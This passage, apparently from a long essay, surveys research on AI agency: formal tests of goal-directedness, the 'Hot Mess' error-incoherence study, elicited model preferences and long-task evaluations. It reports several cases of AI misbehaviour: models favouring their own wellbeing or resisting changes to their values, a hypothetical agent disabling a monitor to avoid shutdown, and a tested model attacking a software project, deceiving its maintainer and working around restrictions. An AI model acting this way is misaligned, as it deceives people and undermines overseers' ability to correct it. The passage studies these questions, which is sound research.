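The country with the automated tax firms could turn off the software at any time. If it did so in the first month, the old staff would come back and little would go wrong. After five years most of them would have retired or forgotten the rules, and after twenty the tax code might be too complicated for anyone to apply by hand. Switching off would get harder every year, but it wouldn't become impossible on any particular day.

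Replacing one company or one AI model should make little difference, because another would take over the same role. Critch makes a similar point about war. Suppose two countries each promise to destroy the other if attacked, and a faulty sensor then reports an attack. The result may be the same whether a computer orders the retaliation or an officer orders it on the computer's advice.

A prediction with no date is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and changes in the complexity of laws. All of these could rise for harmless reasons. It would be more informative to also measure whether people can still reverse a decision when they try.

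### Where AI acts and what AI is

A critic could say that all this describes where AI acts and leaves open what AI is. That is largely true of gradual disempowerment, which could happen with agents, bounded services or predictors. Kulveit and colleagues say gradual disempowerment needs no deliberate action by AI.

The best reply is that we can sometimes predict more from the environment than from the agents in it. Knowing everything about the three owners and their software would tell us less about the final price of a tax return than knowing that there were three firms and no rule against automation. Critch compares the two kinds of explanation to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. The obvious remedy at the level of the agents is to give them better preferences, and at the level of the process it is to reduce the competitive pressure. He thinks both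 are probably necessary.

The criticism does show that an operator can't use the model to work out whether a particular system will obey an order to stop, because that requires knowing about the system itself.

A capable agent could also arise inside the environment. The model allows this, and Hutter expects it. The environment could make such an agent more dangerous, because a company that has dismissed its engineers has fewer people who could notice a problem. This is consistent with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who claim only that people could lose control without such an agent. But if a dangerous agent appeared within a few years, it might take control long before the slower changes in wages, culture and government had gone far.

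### A rival forecast

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also rejects the idea that AI is a separate species with a will of its own, but reaches a much calmer conclusion. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI in scale to the industrial revolution.

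Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for open-ended research tasks. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers, where they agree that progress has been rapid. The result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the tests with better ones.

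Narayanan also said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI, which is close to what Weyl wants.

The two forecasts conflict mainly over what happens to the people who slow things down. They conflict less over speed than they seem to, since gradual disempowerment could also take decades. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines, which AI may help discover faster while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could safely speed up the trials, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. For Kulveit and colleagues, a slow step like this may also be a place where people still have a say.

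Both could be right about different reforms. A regulator that uses simulations to choose which trials to run removes a delay and keeps its authority. If it approves whatever the simulation recommends, because its staff can no longer check the results and other countries approve drugs sooner, it removes the same delay but gives up its authority. The normal-technology forecast depends on institutions mostly managing the first kind of reform, even when the second is cheaper.

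## How can one tell whether a system is an agent?

A regulator that lets an AI system choose which drug trials to run would want to know whether the system has goals of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals if we can predict its behaviour better by assuming it has them than by any other method. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We work out what the system should believe and want, then expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The main alternatives are to predict its behaviour from the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance, or from how the system is meant to work, which he called the design stance.

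*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which we would still have to explain if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is below 20°, turn on the heater" and "keep the room near 20°" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

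The intentional stance fits a chess program very well, even if the program never looks ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention a network from the Go program AlphaGo that plays well without searching through future moves. Its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short and useful description.

The best description of a language model depends on what people are using it for. We can predict its translation of a letter from the letter and the two languages, but when it is running in a loop and repairing software, we can predict much of what it does by assuming that its goal is to make the tests pass.

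### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, from which they work out what a mostly rational system would do. If the two kinds of description start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

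One test of this method used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices based each move on the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. Each possible agent wanted one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 940 times D, so the triangle was almost certainly an agent. When it ran in circles, the device descriptions fitted much better. Random moves fitted both kinds of description badly, and the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

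On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the observer considered only agents with a single fixed goal, the device descriptions were about a trillion times better. When Orseau and colleagues added agents that sometimes change their goals, the agent descriptions were better by an even larger factor. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so the conclusion depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered beforehand.

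The answer also depends on how much computing the observer can do. One program on the list of possible devices could take any goal and calculate what an agent with that goal would do. For an observer who ignores running time, calling a system an agent therefore shortens its description by at most the length of that program. People find the intentional stance useful partly because they can't simulate a chess program's circuits in their heads.

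### Would it change if its effects changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper argues that we can't recognise an agent only from what it does. Its example is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does everything needed to stop the water, but it wouldn't grow if we widened the pipe.

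They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way to the one it chose. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three quarters of the time, and we give it enough attempts to learn this. The mouse now has only a 30% chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right, so if it wants the cheese, it will switch to choosing left. To check whether it also cares about its position for the position's own sake, we can make the chance of cheese the same wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

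A thermostat fails this test. If we connect it to a cooler instead of a heater, it will switch the cooler on when the room gets cold and make the room even colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They reach a similar verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished network usually doesn't.

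A chess program may or may not be an agent, depending on how it chooses moves. Suppose we change the rules so that a player wins by losing their queen. A program that searches ahead using a written copy of the rules will start giving its queen away once we update that copy. A network that picks moves without searching ahead will keep playing ordinary chess until we retrain it.

A language model's weights are usually fixed as well, but we can describe a change to it in words. If we tell a capable model that a command that used to save files now deletes them, it will stop using that command to save its work. It can therefore pass the test without retraining, at least for changes that we can describe and that it believes.

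### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test says only whether a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a measure of degree. Their score is the amount by which a goal improves our predictions of a system's choices compared with guessing at random:

score = average of [log P(choice | goal) − log P(choice | guessing)]

We can't infer how competent a system is from its goal alone. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider each possible level of success and take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. They then use the level at which this behaviour best predicts what the system does.

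In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 50%, so its average logarithm is log 0.5 = −0.69. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives 80% to the cheese's direction and 20% to the other, so its average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

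A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because it is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident.

The scores for separate decisions add up. A thermostat that makes 200 faultless on-or-off decisions can score about 139. A chess program that finds the only best move 40 times in a row, from 30 legal moves each time, scores about 136. So the score measures the evidence that a system pursues a goal, and is a poor measure of how sophisticated the system is. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small simulated world from one square to four, a perfect player's score fell from about 38 to 19.

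A language model's score depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for "aiming" at its own outputs, for the same reason that any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. So we would have to measure something beyond the text, such as whether the model's code passes its tests or whether the model is still running. If we leave out the outcome the model pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

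MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. We can therefore find evidence of a goal about next week without waiting a week. But a high score for goals about tomorrow doesn't show whether the system has goals about anything later.

The three methods need different information:

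| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and actions, a model of the environment, and lists of possible devices and goals | The probability that the system is an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | A list of variables, and experiments that change how they work and let the system adapt | A diagram of the decisions and what they are for |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The system's choices, some outcomes it might care about, and a way to try other behaviour in the same environment | A score from zero upwards |

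MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method requires somebody to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that sets how slippery the ice is. Given the same model of a mouse, the method finds an agent only if the labels are included. A weakness of their own score is that it covers only the conditions in which they observe the system. The robot vacuum cleaner with two instructions and no map would score well until somebody shut the door between the rooms. They suggest combining their score with experiments like Kenton's, which could distinguish a real goal from one that only happens to fit familiar conditions.

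### Optimisation without a boundary

Each of these methods first separates the system from its surroundings. In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimisation that doesn't require this. Kenton and colleagues report that, under his definition, something is an optimising system if we can predict that it will move towards one of a few target states.

A heated room is a simple example. It ends up near 20° whether it starts at 5° or 15°, and it returns there after someone opens a window for a while. The thermostat, heater, air and walls all contribute, and we don't have to say which of them is the agent. The definition also fits the three competing tax firms, whose price would have fallen to $45 whichever owner had automated first.

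The definition also covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, which few people would call an agent. Flint suggested a further property, redirectability, which the room has because turning the thermostat's dial to 23° moves the whole room towards 23°. Kenton and colleagues reply that redirectability doesn't clearly identify the part that makes the decisions, because a change to almost any part will affect the result. For example, a weaker heater would also change the room's final temperature.

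Flint's definition is therefore most useful for working out where a whole system is heading, and less useful to an operator who has to decide which part to switch off.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from a standard account on which an agent has four properties, and argue that each depends on such a choice:

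- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether we find such a source depends on which causes we include in our model.
- An agent has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20° could have the goal of giving that setting, so we need some rule for which goals are meaningful.
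- An agent adapts to what happens. A fixed rule adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but it never adapts in the sense of giving a new response to the same input.

The choice of boundary is especially important for language models. A stored file of weights does nothing, but the same weights run in a loop, with tools and a record of past work, may pursue a task for days. If we also include the company that retrains the model after each failure, the larger system can adapt in ways that the loop can't.

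Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof for later work. They are right that each method needs such choices, and the triangle example supports them. But they go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but someone standing on the track has good reason to measure it against the ground, because that speed determines when the train will reach them. Once we have chosen a frame, the measurement can still be right or wrong.

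### Maximising utility or avoiding surprise

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, compares two definitions of an agent. Both begin with a world model, an account of which states of the world produce which observations and how actions change those states. Both also give the agent beliefs about the present state, which it can't see directly.

The first is the familiar utility maximiser, which updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, however much computation that takes.

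The second is an active predictor, which comes from a theory in neuroscience called active inference. It picks its beliefs from a limited set of simple ones and uses whichever comes closest to the exact answer. Its goal is a probability distribution over observations, which gives high probability to whatever it "wants" to observe. It then chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

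G(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step *t*, zₜ is the hidden state of the world, and g is the goal distribution. E averages over the observations that the policy is likely to produce. The first sum is the average surprise of those observations, measured against the goal. I is the information that the observation is expected to give about the hidden state.

Suppose an animal's goal distribution is an optimistic prediction that gives 95% to feeling warm and 5% to feeling cold. The surprise of feeling warm is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, and the surprise of feeling cold is about 3.0. If the animal has a 90% chance of feeling warm in a shelter and a 30% chance outside, its average surprise is about 0.35 in the shelter and 2.1 outside. It goes into the shelter because the average surprise is lower there, and so achieves its goal by making the prediction come true.

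The information term can change the choice. If one action would reveal which of two equally likely places contains food, that information is worth log 2, or about 0.69. The animal would accept up to that much extra surprise to get it. A utility maximiser also seeks information, but only if it expects to use it. An agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise might settle in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happened.

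The definitions overlap more than their vocabulary suggests. If we set the utility of each observation to log g(x) and drop the information term, the active predictor maximises expected utility. One difference remains: its goals concern only observations, whereas a utility function can also cover the hidden state of the world. An active predictor whose goal is to observe a thermometer reading of 20° might therefore just tamper with the thermometer.

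Unlike the predictor without goals, the active predictor can reduce its surprise by changing the world as well as its predictions. Bengio's design is meant to prevent this.

### A good map doesn't reveal the destination

We might be able to recognise an agent by finding a world model inside it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one kind of agent must have a world model. This agent is given a goal of up to *n* steps and chooses actions to achieve it. If it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

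The method uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times. If it turns left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most 60 times. If it turns right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than 60 times. A competent robot will choose the direction more likely to succeed. We repeat this with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches from right to left at around 70, we can infer that the door probably opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

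If P is the true probability of some change in the environment and P̂ is our estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle goals with 101 steps gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points. With 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.7 points. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

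The original proof assumes that the world is finite and has fixed rules, and that the agent can see all of it and doesn't randomise. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, and it still recovered a fairly accurate model of a world with 20 states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise or see only part of the world, and showed that competence at far fewer goals is enough. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that needs only immediate results, because it can behave perfectly without learning these probabilities.

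*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has many meanings. The term can even cover a policy that contains a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the policy, but they don't show that the agent uses it to plan.

We also can't use the theorem to find out what the agent wants, because somebody supplies the goal as an input. The agent would use the same knowledge of a dam to flood a valley or to keep it dry, depending on the goal it was given. A predictor like Bengio's Scientist AI could have an excellent world model without any goal about the world.

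We usually can't infer a system's goal from its behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A mouse that walks away from cheese may dislike it, or may think the cheese is in the other direction. To tell which, we need to know something about the mouse's beliefs, for example by checking whether it can see the cheese.

### Fact, degree or description?

The question of whether a system is an agent has no single answer until we specify where the system ends, which outcomes matter and which conditions we care about. Once we have, it is a matter of fact whether a goal predicts the system's behaviour and whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

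Agency is usually a matter of degree and can be judged on more than one scale. A chess program can pursue one goal very well in a tiny world, while a language model may pursue many goals less reliably in a much larger one. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) similarly doesn't treat agency in living things as all-or-nothing. It separates self-maintenance, goal-directedness, anticipation and the ability to develop new standards of success.

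Calling an AI system an agent, a service or a character doesn't change what it will do. If it disables a monitoring program during a long task, we still need to know why. We could repeat the task and tell the system that the monitor can no longer shut it down. If it then leaves the monitor alone, it was probably trying to avoid shutdown. If it disables the monitor anyway, it may have had another reason, such as freeing memory, or it may not have believed us.

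## Do AI systems pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable?

Repeating a task can also show whether a system's mistakes have anything in common. An agent with the wrong goal should make mistakes that serve that goal. If a system fails in a different way each time, a wrong goal is a poor explanation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how very capable AI systems are likely to fail.

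The 2026 study built on a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, ran in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. The more intelligent an entity seemed to one group, the less coherent it seemed to the other. But the instructions for judging coherence combined two different ideas, how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A large company may have many aims without its departments working against one another. The survey also recorded only eleven people's opinions, whereas the 2026 study measured how models behave.

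### What error-incoherence measures

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the right result and the model's average result. Variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter, added up over all the questions in a set:

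Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a score of 1 means its results scatter around the right answer and are correct on average.

Suppose two models each try many times to repair the same program, and ten automatic tests check every repair. Each test fails in half of the older model's attempts and a tenth of the newer model's. If we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, a test that fails with probability *p* has an error of *p*, a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).

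| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 90% |

The newer model fails a fifth as often as the older one, and its results vary less between attempts. Its error incoherence is still higher, because its bias fell proportionally more than its variance.

The researchers used this calculation for programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version that compares probabilities instead of passes and failures. Other versions of the formula gave similar results.

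### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every question.

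They then sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote, or how many actions the models took, before finishing. Longer reasoning was associated with higher error-incoherence in every set of tasks. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, though this was an extreme case that the researchers picked for its high variance.

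Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The researchers found the same result on SWE-bench when they compared attempts with many actions to those with few.

A critic on the forum LessWrong suggested that how the questions were written might explain the scatter instead. A short argument might support only one of a question's wrong answers, while a longer argument could support any of them. Long attempts would then produce more scattered errors whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that long reasoning and scattered errors occur together, not that the extra reasoning causes the scatter.

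Another result casts doubt on the idea that longer reasoning itself makes errors more incoherent. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, letting them think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that spontaneously reasons for much longer than usual may be doing so because it is having trouble with the task.

Other readers thought the main finding was obvious, since models make more random mistakes on harder tasks. But scatter doesn't necessarily make up a larger share of the error when a model makes more mistakes. Of the two models in the example, the one that fails more often has the lower error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, tasks that took more actions had both more error and a higher share of scatter, which the arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee.

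### Does size help?

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

The abstract of Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper emphasises the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, called this selective. For example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups for Google's Gemma 3 models, and rose slightly only in the hardest. The post is right that the results are mixed, but they still count against the assumption that scale alone makes errors more systematic.

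For a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser's task was to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

*x* is the current position, *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* makes the valley 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers. Each learned to read a position as a string of digits and predict the optimiser's next step. It then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpreted this as learning the right target before learning to reach it reliably.

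This is weaker evidence about goals than it sounds. The networks always output the most probable digit, so they followed the same path whenever they started from the same place. The variance in this experiment is therefore a spread between different starting points, not inconsistency between attempts at one task. The LessWrong post adds that the small networks missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different target. Their bias measures a lack of ability, so it is little evidence of how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

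Averaging several attempts gave a clearer result. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's probabilities from up to 32 attempts at the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. Averaging nine attempts by the newer model in the example would reduce its variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. An agent can't average actions such as sending an email, but it can draft several plans and compare them before it acts. Greater consistency may therefore come from the software around a model as well as from the model itself.

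### A share of a shrinking total

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when future AI systems fail, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

According to the LessWrong post, the share of error that comes from variance can't support this conclusion. Suppose a model's variance is one in a thousand and its bias is one in a million. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, but it rarely errs, so it could pursue a harmful goal very competently. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consistent but pursues no goal.

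The measure also depends on what the researchers count as an error. A model that hid a harmful goal during the tests would give the right answers, so the goal would not add to its measured bias or variance. The researchers replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce the wrong outcome. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but it would avoid doing so during the tests.

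Hägele and colleagues accepted other criticisms. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. They also agreed that they had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. They revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and replaced the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the claim that it doesn't imply more coherent errors.

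The researchers still defend their general approach because trends in the errors of small models have often predicted the errors of large ones, and they trust such measurements more than thought experiments. Those trends are a good reason to expect large models to make scattered errors on hard exam questions, but a weaker reason to expect scattered goals, since the study didn't measure goals.

Their conclusion also allows for one kind of consistent misbehaviour. If developers reward the wrong thing, a model that learns perfectly from those rewards will do the wrong thing every time. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their results can't show how common such misbehaviour is. They think research on badly chosen rewards has become relatively more important.

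Scattered errors can have different causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between an agent losing track of an early instruction, never checking for a danger, and understanding the situation but choosing badly. Its author suggests repeating failed attempts with the forgotten instruction placed just before the decision. If that prevents the failure, the agent probably failed because it forgot the instruction, not because it had bad values. The author expects forgetting to explain most of the scatter in long attempts but hasn't run the test.

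### Preferences over 500 outcomes

A different line of research looks for consistency in what models choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for one letter. They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers:

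P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

The left side is the chance that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*. μ is an outcome's average utility and σ is how much that utility varies between answers. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

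The more capable a model was, the better a single utility function fitted its choices. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer, and made up fewer than 1% of the triples tested in the largest models. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The coherence theorems require these properties.

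Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities matched models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In another test, the values models assigned to intermediate situations matched how likely those situations were to lead to good outcomes. The match disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

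GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were less likely to choose futures in which their preferences had reversed. This resembles the goal preservation Bostrom predicted, but the models were only answering questions, and Mazeika and colleagues don't take the answers as evidence that models resist changes to their preferences in practice. Larger models also tended to choose against gaining power by force, which fits the prediction less well.

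### Do the preferences survive a different question?

A forced choice can't show that a model has no preference or refuses to compare the options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with a five-point scale whose midpoint valued them equally. The models' scores became more uniform. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. The ranking may reflect something the models learned, but it is misleading to call it the rate at which they would trade lives if they could decline.

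Wording can also affect the preferences a model expresses. When an independent researcher made the tradeoff in each choice explicit, GPT-4o's preferences among nations and religions became much weaker. Letting the model reason before it answered also brought the exchange rates closer to 1:1.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferences survived Mazeika and colleagues' own checks: translation into seven languages, changes of phrasing and capitalisation, new labels for the options and the addition of unrelated text. None of these changes gave the model a different task, so Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They then compared the results with those from the bare question.

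The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The average rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable than the order. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about two and a half times the lowest.

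Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the test, was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that greater capability steadily produces one fixed set of values.

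This pattern would be expected under the simulator account, since a different document implies a different author. The model may instead keep the same preferences and change its guess about what the reader wants to hear. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations. Either way, a utility function measured in one context is a poor guide to small differences in another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) raises a similar doubt about models that judge what a described person would prefer, even when listed prices supply a common unit.

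A preference can also be stable without motivating anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low.

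If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they liked. Other AI models, which judged the entries without seeing the promised prizes, preferred the entry with the better prize 51% of the time, no better than chance. The writing models could do better work when asked. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 77% of comparisons, and entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61%.

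The models might have ignored the prizes because they knew the competition was fictional. But the promised consequences did affect the work, at least when they involved things the models had probably learned to avoid in training. When the prize was something generally harmful, the entries got worse, winning only about 40% of comparisons against entries with no prize. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found are real regularities in models' answers, but that is much less than having a goal and working towards it.

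### What a day's work shows

Long tasks provide more direct evidence of consistent action. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. These horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

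If we assume that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour of human work, we can convert these time horizons into error rates. With a one-hour horizon, half of the attempts fail in each hour of work, compared with about 2.5% for a 27-hour horizon. On the same assumption, the newer model would finish 80% of tasks that take a person nearly nine hours, and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes. Real tasks don't carry an even risk, and METR changed its tasks over the period, so these figures are only a rough guide.

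This progress is compatible with the finding about error-incoherence, because a model can fail far less often while a growing share of its remaining failures is random. To finish work of this length, though, a model has to remember what the task is for, notice when something has gone wrong and find another approach. By that standard, models have become much more consistent at pursuing the goals people give them.

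The closest thing to a replication of the *Hot Mess* study on newer models is *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which also concerns long tasks. It examined repeated attempts by models from 11 families. On many tasks, successful attempts by different models used tools in much the same way. Capable agents often failed because random choices gradually led them away from this pattern, and seldom because of a single early mistake. This fits the idea that errors build up over a long attempt. The study didn't compare bias with variance as *Hot Mess* did, so it supports the general idea more than the precise measurements.

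Persistence can also vary for mundane reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, examined nearly 7,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent and concluded in April that it had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest solution over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If a change meant to shorten the model's answers can make it give up sooner, its persistence probably doesn't come from a deep-seated goal of finishing the work.

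Finishing a long task doesn't show that a model has preferences about what happens afterwards, although a longer task means a longer period in which an interruption would hinder the model's work.

### Goal, fixation or habit?

During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the test with the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and says no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, both in evaluations and in internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

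Such behaviour could have at least three explanations, which we can tell apart by when the behaviour should recur. Suppose an agent has to publish a program by this evening, but a security rule prevents it from doing so.

- If the agent has a standing goal, such as gaining access to more computers, it should look for ways to break the rule in other tasks as well, including tasks that the rule doesn't affect.
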